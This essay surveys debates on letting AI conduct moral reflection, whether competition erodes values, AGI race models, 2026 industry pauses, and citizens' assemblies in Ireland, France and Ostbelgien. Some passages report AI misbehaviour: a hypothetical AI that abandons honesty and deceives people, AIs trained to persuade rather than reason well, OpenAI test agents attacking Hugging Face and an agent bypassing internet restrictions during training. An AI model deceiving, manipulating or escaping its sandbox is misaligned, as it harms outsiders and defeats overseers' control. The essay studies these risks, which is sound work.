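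A short reflection does not need an inspectorate that lasts for centuries, but a country that reflects alone could still fall behind economically. Under the growth formula used earlier, a country that grows at 2 percent for three years, while a rival with the same starting output grows at 3 percent, ends with about 49 percent of their combined output. If the rival grows at 30 percent, the share falls to about 33 percent. AI that speeds up reflection may also speed up economic growth, so a wait of a few years may set a country back as much as a much longer wait would today.

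Like MacAskill, Adelstein points to past moral errors, and he sees them as a reason not to build AIs that freeze present values. He does not think this argument depends on objective moral truths, since careful thought can improve decisions without them. If such truths exist, he wants the AIs to follow them. If not, he wants them to act like a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. Unlike Yudkowsky's procedure, this gives an answer when values fail to converge, but somebody has to decide which process of reflection is ideal.

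Adelstein guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than a tenth of that, or under 1 percent of the best. On those figures, a hand-off with a 2 percent chance of producing the best future would be better than leaving the future unsteered, even if it otherwise produced nothing of value. He does not recommend that gamble. The best reason to refuse it is that waiting could improve the odds enormously, so his conditions for a hand-off matter as much as his argument for one.

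He sets six conditions. The AIs should be aligned, as shown by their good behavior when they could get away with misbehaving, or by research that reveals their motives. They should be coherent, with stable preferences that change only for good reasons. They should have no wish to make their present values permanent. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over. They should also be better at philosophy than the best humans, which professional philosophers could help judge. And they should be well tested, first on lower-stakes work such as running a company, and then as advisers on major decisions.

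An AI that can revise its values can also revise the ones that made it safe. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that something else matters more, and begins deceiving people. Testing the AI beforehand would show only how it behaved before its values changed.

### Checking moral reasoning

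No later result shows whether a moral answer was right, whereas a company run by an AI makes or loses money and a forecaster eventually finds out whether she was right. Carlsmith points out that people can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but they still have to ask whether it settled in the right place. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein calls this the biggest part of the challenge. He puts the chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 percent.

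Small errors in reasoning can build up without outside checks. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argued that people should test their moral ideas by acting on them, because each step of pure reasoning may introduce a mistake. If every step were independently 99 percent reliable, a 100-step argument would be free of mistakes only about 37 percent of the time.

Adelstein offers two main plans for building AIs that reason well about ethics, and reports no trial of either. In the first, which he calls an escalating ladder, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train better ones. The better AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. One commenter on Forethought did not find this at all obvious, and Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought,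 doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs that form beliefs in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test which AIs did best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. Adelstein admits that the best methods for those fields may not be the best for ethics, and that ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

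When a commenter pressed him on this, he agreed to add test questions from fields such as ethics where people are already confident of the answer. That would catch some bad reasoners. But a test based on Aristotle's confident judgments would have penalized an AI for condemning slavery. The Forethought interview covers a related danger, that selecting against moral conclusions humans find weird could lock in something mediocre.

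Adelstein would put more trust in conclusions that differently built AIs all reach. Agreement is good evidence when the AIs make independent mistakes, but AIs that learned from the same human writing may make the same ones. The online *Dialogue* on whether goodness is a natural concept includes the thesis that recent frontier models have grasped what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. If that is right, their agreement is stronger evidence. But a model that only mirrored thoughtful people well would give many of the same answers.

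Graders also have to judge a moral argument largely by whether it convinces them. Suppose arguments vary in quality and, independently, in persuasiveness, and a grader's score is the sum of the two. If both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_q for quality and σ_p for persuasiveness, then the average share of an above-average score that comes from better quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_p^2}$$

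If persuasiveness and quality vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real, but if persuasiveness varies three times as much, only a tenth of it is. Training an AI on such scores would therefore teach it to persuade, especially on questions where graders can hardly tell good arguments from bad. The ladder could make this worse, because each generation of graders would learn from the last what a good argument looks like.

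Asking people afterwards may not help. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict how people's answers to a question will change depending on how it presents the question. Researchers could test for this by having the AI argue for opposite conclusions before two similar audiences. If it persuaded both, each audience's agreement would be weak evidence for the conclusion it accepted. Carlsmith also recommends tools that examine how an AI reached its conclusion. These could expose an AI whose stated reasons were not its real ones, but they would be less useful for detecting one that reasoned sincerely from bad intuitions.

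Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He also suspects that ethics may have no objectively correct method, in which case people would have to teach AIs a distinctively human way of reasoning. He would start with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and use their help on the harder philosophical problems, rather than build AIs that people must trust to rule.

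Some readers doubt that an AI could ever qualify. One commenter on Forethought compared it to someone sheltered by wealth, and would not trust its moral reasoning until it had shown virtue while facing real pain and possible extinction. Adelstein's sequel addresses a similar worry, that moral insight may require consciousness. He replies that AIs can pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness is necessary, people should create conscious AIs to do the reflecting. But people would then be creating beings that might suffer, without yet knowing what they owed them.

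### Binding verdicts and advice

Even if an AI reasoned well, people would have to decide what authority to give it. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that completes the whole long reflection in an hour, using the equivalent of millions of years of human thought, and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Requiring society to obey it would be illiberal. If the AI may only propose policies and defend them in public debate, it might struggle to convince anyone, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure it would have a large effect.

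Adelstein agrees that advice would often fail. He notes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat, and he expects most people to ignore an AI that tells them to take wild animal suffering seriously. The moral errors that survive are also likely to be the ones people least want to correct. He therefore prefers to let the AIs decide, and says that a chess beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve them. But Carlsen's wins are evidence of his skill, and no moral reasoner can have a record of that kind.

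Adelstein denies that a hand-off has to be illiberal. People already let elected representatives decide for them, and digital minds with political rights could come to outnumber humans and outvote them lawfully. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. But voters can remove a representative, and Adelstein suggests that an early hand-off should be reversible too, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He says a full hand-off would eventually give AIs control of the legal system, however, so the process would work only if the AIs chose to honour it.

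Several arrangements fall between obedience and advice. Adelstein proposes that governments could require the leading AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to seize power, but would not catch errors that all the AIs shared. He also suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with distant space. Most people might accept that, but it would give the AIs the irreversible decisions that Ord most wants to postpone.

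A legislature could also bind itself to debate each of the AI's recommendations within six months, publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and hold a recorded vote. Legislators could then no longer silently ignore unwelcome advice, and their replies might expose weak points in the AI's reasoning. They could still publish empty replies, and the law would need to limit the number of recommendations, because thousands would overwhelm them. This arrangement gives the AI's arguments a hearing and leaves the decision with people, but it does little for beings whose interests most voters don't care about. AI mediators, which help people deliberate without supplying the conclusion, would leave people to do more of the moral reasoning themselves.

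Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" suggests a somewhat stronger power. An AI could have the right to delay an irreversible decision, such as a permanent grant of territory in space, for two years while the legislature reconsidered. A mistaken delay would usually do limited harm, although two years could be too long in a close race with a rival. The power would be useless against wrongs already under way, such as factory farming, because delay just allows them to continue.

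### Conclusions people have not reached themselves

Some people would object to a hand-off even if the AI were always right. They might say that a moral conclusion has no authority over people who cannot see the reasons for it, or that much of its value comes from working it out. For Habermas, obeying the AI's verdict without accepting its reasons would be another case of power replacing agreement. Yudkowsky, who shares part of this concern, wrote that his AI's output would have "no moral authority" and that people should invent their own philosophies. He wanted the AI to provide something like emergency first aid, and guessed that even showing people its reasoning would harm them.

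Adelstein's best reply compares a moral error to a poisoned drink. If you would refuse the drink once you knew about the poison, you have a reason not to drink it now, no matter who discovered the poison. The reply is stronger when the error harms someone else. People freed from slavery by decree are free even if their former owners never understand why slavery was wrong, and it would be perverse to keep them enslaved until the owners understood.

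This reply answers the claim that such conclusions are worthless, but it works less well for questions about how people should live their own lives. When a society asks whether a life without paid work would be good, an answer may be good partly because the people living that life endorse it. The reply also assumes that somebody has reliably detected the poison, but moral conclusions can't be checked with a laboratory test.

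Discussing what he called distance, Yudkowsky held that in everyday life nobody should act on a guess about a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If an AI can explain a conclusion well enough for people to examine it and come to agree, they have reached it with help, like a student following someone else's proof. Otherwise they have to take the conclusion on trust, and trust is a much better reason to heed a warning than to let the AI choose their goals.

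## Does competition wear values away?

If competition didn't erode people's values, they would have less reason to pause it or to hand moral choices to an AI. People who fear this erosion have described three ways it could happen. Groups that keep a value may shrink, groups under pressure may give the value up, or institutions may stop needing the people who hold it. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

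### Selection, sacrifice and lost leverage

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines selection leading minds that run on computers to outsource more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but nobody in it is conscious. He also suggests that humour, art and play evolved partly as ways of showing off one's qualities. If easier ways to do this appear, people who don't spend time on play will outcompete those who still do. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, which could tax or restrict ways of life that spread by displacing better ones.

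Selection is the mechanism behind the share formula, and it depends on all of the formula's assumptions: that the growth gap lasts, that nobody can redistribute the gains, and that the rivals can't agree to slow down. Suppose one group grows at 2 percent a year and an equally large rival grows at 3 percent. A yearly transfer of half a percent of output from the faster group to the slower would keep the two groups the same size, provided it raised the slower group's growth by as much as it lowered the faster group's.

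Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, focuses mainly on sacrifice. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) starts with AI developers who cut corners on safety because they are racing each other. Dafoe argues that intense competition creates the same temptation wherever a human value conflicts with competitive performance, and he calls the result value erosion. His examples from today's economy are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how sacrifice and selection work together, since groups that don't adopt what gives their rivals an advantage may lose their resources to those rivals.

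Sacrifice doesn't require a growth gap. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 100 to either of them. Each pays for its bid with money it would otherwise spend on protecting customers' privacy, which it values just as much as profit. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on bidding, so a firm that spends *x* against a rival's *y* expects to gain

$$100\cdot\frac{x}{x+y}-x$$

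When each firm does the best it can against the other, each gives up 25 units of privacy protection, 50 in total, and their chances are still even. Their chances would have been the same if they had agreed to give up 1 unit each. Neither firm grows faster than the other at any point, so market shares would not reveal the loss of privacy protection.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose leverage over economies and states. It argues that these institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national output and pay for labour is about 60 percent. If AI does the work better, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that don't,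 and states will face the same pressure from other states.

People could grow richer while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal within the states they live in. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

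In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argues that democracy owes more to past competition between countries than to moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. If he is right, competition favours whichever values help people win at the time, and AI could change which values those are.

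| Mechanism | Does it need a lasting growth gap? | Does redistribution stop it? | Does agreement among rivals stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among groups | Yes | Yes, if it offsets the gap | Yes |
| Sacrifice under pressure | No, since equal rivals can both give a value up | Partly, since a shared prize is less worth fighting over | Yes |
| Loss of leverage | Only between those who rely on AI and those who rely on people | Disputed | Only if they agree to keep relying on people |

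### Taxes, ownership and the rentier state

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how voters would respond. If AI displaced most workers, a large majority would demand redistribution, and democracies usually respond to such demands. Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes could keep people fed, but expect markets to serve AI systems more and people less. Goldstein and Salib reply that the state can choose what share of the wealth to give people. If people had most of the purchasing power, they would remain the economy's main customers, regardless of who did the work.

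That reply works well inside one country. A government that always gave its people 60 percent of national income would keep their share from shrinking, however fast the AI economy grew. But the tax needed to do this may become much heavier over time. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the transition into two stages. In the first, labour matters less but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes would then have to take resources from the AI systems that produced most of the wealth, as well as from rich people.

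Countries that redistribute may also fall behind their rivals. Suppose AI lets an economy grow at 10 percent a year if it reinvests everything it can, while a country that taxes AI to support its people grows at 7 percent. If two such countries start with equal output, the one that taxes AI will have about 20 percent of their combined output after 50 years. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) examines a claim by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that only a global progressive capital tax could keep inequality from growing extreme. If countries that redistribute do fall behind in this way, redistribution protects people in the long run only if rivals agree to it too.

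The two sides also disagree about why states listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Because these states need little from ordinary taxpayers, they can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to behave similarly.

Goldstein and Salib object that this misapplies the theory. Hazem Beblawi, one of the scholars who developed it, limited it to states that live mainly on rents from abroad and need only a few people to collect them. He said that even a substantial domestic rent would not be enough. A typical Gulf state owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a state that taxed AI companies would depend on the citizens who owned them. Those owners could withhold taxes or threaten to halt production, much as workers can strike. Goldstein and Salib add that Norway has vast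 oil wealth, but its government still depends on elections and private firms and remains responsive.

Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's definition, but the worry depends instead on how many people the state has to keep satisfied, which could be very few if a dozen people owned nearly all the AI. Goldstein and Salib agree that ownership matters and complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about it. They also argue that voters could easily expropriate or regulate even a single dominant company. This assumes that elections still decide who controls the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders and an automated security force might not. If the government owned the only advanced AI, it would be in a position close to the Gulf state's.

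Norway was also a democracy long before it found oil, so it is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a windfall, but weak evidence that one would develop or recover where citizens lack leverage. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* takes a similar middle position, arguing that cheap AI labour would remove a major force that pushes countries to work for their citizens, though existing democracies might carry on for some time without it.

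People may also keep some economic power without help from the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear but points out that some people would still earn a large income from capital. It acknowledges that these people would be a small fraction of humanity. They would also have to own the right assets, and a fund that tracks today's companies might miss the ones that come to dominate.

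Goldstein and Salib also question whether wages would disappear. Even if AI were better at everything, people could still earn a living at tasks that AI systems were too busy to do, and the more valuable the AIs' time was, the better those tasks would pay. The argument fails if AI and people compete for the same scarce inputs, such as energy or land, because wages might then not cover the cost of staying alive.

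### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

The best-known historical case of values surviving competition is Britain's campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade between 1807 and 1867. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that it cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. Britain had dominated both the slave trade and the sugar production that relied on it. The campaign hurt British planters and caused quarrels with other maritime powers, yet Britain remained the world's leading economy for most of the period.

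The share formula helps explain how Britain could afford this. A country that gives up 2 percent of its income each year, but grows as fast as an equal rival, keeps about 49.5 percent of their combined income. If the campaign had instead cut Britain's annual growth rate by 2 percentage points, its share would have fallen to roughly a quarter after sixty years. A country can therefore make a very expensive moral commitment without losing much influence, provided the expense does not slow its growth.

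Britain also had the world's strongest navy and was the first country to industrialize, so it could lose some of its economic lead without danger. It used its navy and a network of treaties to make other countries give up the slave trade too, which reduced what those countries could gain by continuing. Kaufmann and Pape credit the policy largely to religious reformers whose support governments needed in Parliament. They also consider it the most expensive moral action of its kind in modern history, so other countries probably haven't often done the same. The case disproves the claim that competition always destroys costly values, but it is much weaker evidence that a country without such a lead would keep them.

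### Where competition rewards safety

Sometimes a value helps its holders compete. Parents pay more for safer baby products, and carmakers advertise their crash ratings, so a manufacturer that neglects safety may lose customers. But buyers don't always want safety enough to pay for it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2 percent of its buyers took them.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. A family will pay for brakes that protect the family, but a company that rents an AI agent may not pay extra to protect strangers on the internet. Competition is therefore likely to support the safety measures that customers notice and value, and to create pressure to cut the rest. Even a competitor that bears all the risk itself may accept more danger to keep up in a close contest, as an athlete might train through an injury.

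### A model of the race to AGI

AI developers are a useful test because many say they value caution and also say they are racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety.

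If the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

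A simplified example shows why. Suppose somebody will build AGI anyway, with an even chance of doom. Doom costs every firm 150, and a safe AGI gives the winner 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 75. If it races with an even chance of winning, it still expects to lose 75 from doom, but it also has a one-in-four chance of gaining 100:

$$-75+\tfrac14\times100=-50$$

Racing is the better choice, even though everyone would prefer that nobody built AGI. The loss of 75 appears on both sides of the comparison, so increasing it does not change the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a model of when to deploy AGI, where the shared risk cancels out and deters nobody.

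The cancellation depends on a firm's restraint having no effect on the danger. If staying out lowered the chance of doom from 50 to 30 percent, the firm would expect to lose only 45, and restraint would be better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that can each pause or race at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are tied, they both pause if their AI is only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if it is far beyond. Faster safety research does not rule out racing.

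*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because people overestimate the benefits of winning and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the Chicago model, a firm that could credibly commit to moving slowly would lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them could be better off. Other policies have less predictable effects. Restricting computing power may backfire, because giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few competitors.

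These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't measure how real firms behave. The Chicago model focuses on the prize for being first. If customers or courts punished unsafe developers heavily enough, firms would have a reason outside the race to invest in safety.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest evidence of erosion among AI developers. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Anthropic was in a close race and made an unconditional commitment depend on its competitive position, much as Dafoe's argument predicts.

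The company may still care about safety as much as it did before, though. A developer could sincerely conclude that pausing alone would only pass the lead to someone less careful. Its behaviour would then change without any change in its values, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether its values had changed too. The old pledge was also the kind of commitment the Chicago model recommends, but it could slow rivals only if they believed the company would keep it.

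Events later in the year suggest the opposite. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

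In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported that the company paused nearly all other training and tool use for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

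These pauses delayed the companies in an intense race, so competition had not removed all restraint. But each company was also responding to problems that could harm it directly, since a model that attacks outsiders invites lawsuits and drives away customers. The summer pauses were brief, too. If a developer's models doubled in capability every four months by some measure, a complete two-week halt would leave it about 8 percent behind where it would have been. The pauses show that companies will accept a delay of weeks after an alarming incident, but accepting a delay of years without such an incident would be much harder.

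The companies' own leaders seem to think that greater restraint requires agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Evaluators slow a company down very little compared with its rivals, but a company that slowed down alone could lose the lead.

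Support for a slower pace was also uneven. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed a model. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. As of 7 October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced resuming the paused training, and no binding agreement on pace seems to have followed.

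The pauses also matter for the forecast of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. A pause lasting years would challenge that assumption, but a delay of a few weeks hardly does.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Britain had a commanding lead when it acted against the slave trade, and Anthropic's new policy makes a pause depend on having one. The most informative case would therefore be a company or country that keeps up a costly restraint for years without a lead. The restraint should protect outsiders, so that customers don't reward it, and should not follow a recent scandal. Rivals should be gaining ground by refusing to copy it. If several such restraints survived, fears of erosion would look exaggerated. If they usually disappeared as rivals pulled further ahead and returned when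 rivals accepted the same limits, that would be strong evidence of erosion and would make a simple change of mind a less likely explanation.

The fear that voters will lose leverage needs a different test. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes in several democracies while wages shrank to a small part of national income, Goldstein and Salib would expect voters to keep their purchasing power and their ability to remove governments. Kulveit and colleagues would expect elections to continue while public spending and policy responded less and less to what voters wanted. Countries where a few people owned most of the AI would be especially informative, because most voters there would have little economic power and would have to rely on their votes for protection.

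## Do citizens' assemblies deliberate well about moral questions?

Even voters who keep their leverage need somewhere to work out what to use it for. Many governments have tried citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Some have taken on plainly moral questions, such as whether to allow abortion or assisted dying.

### How an assembly works

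Organizers usually start by inviting thousands of people at random. Suppose they write to 20,000 people and 1,000 volunteer. The volunteers will probably be better educated and more interested in politics than the people who ignored the letter. The organizers then hold a second lottery, which picks perhaps 100 of the volunteers so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. The second lottery corrects only for traits the organizers measure. If people with strong views on abortion are more likely to volunteer, the assembly will have too many of them unless the organizers also ask about those views.

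Members then hear from experts, and often from campaigners and people with personal experience. They discuss what they heard in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the most talkative from taking over. After several meetings they draft recommendations, vote on them and hand them to a legislature, which is normally free to reject them. In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis compared eight European schemes and found that most were purely advisory. They think good deliberation depends on trained facilitators, experts with a range of views, and a timetable flexible enough for members to learn the subject.

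Choosing members by lot removes some of the competition in ordinary politics. Members don't campaign for their seats or defend them at the next election, so they can change their minds without risking their jobs. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired Ireland's assembly, contrasted its exchange of information and justifications with a "competition between conflicting interests", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. Interest groups can still compete to influence the members, especially over who gets to present evidence.

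### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and abortion remained illegal in almost all cases. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly to consider the amendment, among other subjects. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, lists 99 participants and describes their role as consultative. They spent five weekends on abortion, ending in April 2017.

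*Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* describes how, on the last weekend, the members agreed which issues to vote on, then agreed the exact wording, and then voted. In *Ballot 1*, they voted on whether to keep the existing clause in full, and a majority for keeping it would have ended the voting. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* reported that 91 members voted by secret ballot and rejected the clause by almost seven to one. They then chose to replace it rather than simply repeal it, by 12 percentage points. In a third ballot, they voted 51 to 38 for a replacement that would explicitly authorize the Oireachtas to legislate on abortion, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*.

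Members also voted to recommend that the law allow abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, for certain reasons up to 22 weeks, and for a few reasons at any stage. Amnesty International (2017), which was campaigning for a more liberal law, reported two-thirds support for abortion on request in early pregnancy. The Journal reported that 59 percent wanted no time limit on abortion in cases of fatal foetal abnormalities.

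The one clear flaw in the ballots was that members had to choose between repeal and replacement before they voted on what the replacement would be. A member who preferred repeal to some replacements but not to others had to guess which one would win. A single ballot on which members ranked all the options would have avoided this. Campaigners had been calling for repeal, so the vote for replacement confused people outside the assembly and drew criticism. *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, attributes the confusion and criticism partly to the order of the votes.

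A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the Eighth Amendment and let the Oireachtas legislate on abortion. Since January 2019, Irish law has allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. After 12 weeks, it allows abortion on fewer grounds than the assembly recommended. The 12-week limit appears to still be in place as of October 2026.

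The share of assembly members who supported early abortion on request was very close to the share of voters who backed change in the referendum. This suggests that the members had not drifted far from the public. It doesn't show that they led public opinion, because Irish views had been moving in that direction for years and voters had also been through a long campaign. The assembly may have done more to persuade politicians that a referendum was safe than to change anyone's moral views.

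### The end of life in France

France asked its citizens' convention whether the rules on end-of-life care suited the situations patients faced. According to CESE, the national advisory council that organized the convention, 184 people chosen by lot debated for 27 days over nine sessions from December 2022 to April 2023.

At a first round of votes in February, which 167 of the 184 members attended, 75 percent wanted to legalize active assistance in dying and 19 percent opposed it, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Some 72 percent supported assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the lethal drug, and 66 percent supported euthanasia, in which someone else gives it. Even if all 17 absent members had been opponents, support for active assistance would have been about 68 percent. CESE reported final support of 75.6 percent among those voting, so the last weeks of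 work hardly changed the balance.

The members also made 67 proposals on palliative care, home care and related matters. CESE announced that 92 percent voted to adopt the whole report. About 24 percent had not backed active assistance, but only 8 percent did not back the report. If roughly the same people voted both times, at least two-thirds of those who had not backed active assistance still supported a report that recommended it. One member, Jean-Noël Jourdan, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position. The vote on the report is good evidence that most of the losing side thought the process had treated them fairly, though people can reason fairly and still reach the wrong moral conclusion.

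Parliament took much longer. Bluewin's *Aide à mourir* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill, which lapsed when President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in 2024. Olivier Falorni, a member of parliament, introduced a new one in March 2025. The Senate rejected it three times, and the government gave the National Assembly the final say. Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the bill on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions. Of the deputies who voted for or against it, 55 percent were in favour, compared with three-quarters of the convention.

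Under the new law, patients must be adults, French or settled in France, and able to decide freely. They must have a serious, incurable illness in an advanced or terminal phase. They must also have suffering that treatment cannot relieve, or that they find unbearable after refusing or stopping treatment. They take the drug themselves unless they physically can't.

The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August with three reservations, two of them about conscientious objection, according to La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*. The government published the law five days later, as RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026) reported. Ministers still had to issue the decrees to implement it, which were expected in early 2027, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026).

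### Measuring changes of mind

Neither country's votes had a control group, so they can't show how much deliberation changed people's opinions. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to measure this. Researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they deliberate, and don't ask them to agree on anything.

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters travelled to Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend they read balanced briefing material, questioned experts and discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in moderated small groups. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without deliberating. Fishkin and colleagues reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021).

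Some of the changes were very large. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a publicly funded savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Participants from each party also grew warmer toward the other, and the control group showed no comparable change. However, people willing to spend a weekend deliberating may be unusually open to persuasion, so the same event might have changed the views of more reluctant people less.

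In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and different colleagues compared the two groups again about a year later. The deliberators still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. But people can stay more engaged and still return to their old opinions, so lasting engagement is not evidence that the weekend's changes in opinion on immigration lasted.

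Moving closer together is also a poor measure of moral progress. If white Americans had deliberated about slavery in 1850 and met in the middle, the abolitionists among them would have ended up worse reasoners. The experiment shows that a few days of structured discussion can change strongly held political opinions, which is necessary for correcting a moral error but doesn't guarantee it.

### A permanent council in German-speaking Belgium

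The German-speaking part of Belgium (Ostbelgien) has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, which makes laws on areas including health and education. In February 2019 the parliament voted to make citizens' assemblies a permanent part of its work. El Herfi and colleagues call the resulting scheme the most legally and politically integrated of the eight they compared. It is the best available test of whether a society can keep deliberating.

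Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes a Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, that chooses topics and decides the size of each new assembly. Each assembly hears experts and writes non-binding recommendations, which the parliament must debate twice within a year. Velghe, Gebauer and colleagues, in *Sustaining Influence*, add that politicians must either carry out a recommendation or formally justify not doing so. The time commitment is modest. A recruitment notice from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community describes about five Saturday meetings, two weeks apart.

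The first six assemblies dealt with care, inclusive education, affordable housing, digital skills, the integration of immigrants and emotional skills in schools. The seventh, in November 2025, asked how to make old age rewarding. The following March, the members met politicians to discuss the parliamentary committees' responses (Parliament of the German-speaking Community, *Ausschuss IV* record). By then the scheme had survived the pandemic, an election and a change of government. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have observed the scheme since it began, credit its survival partly to a decree that makes the assemblies mandatory (*The Ostbelgien Model*, 2025).

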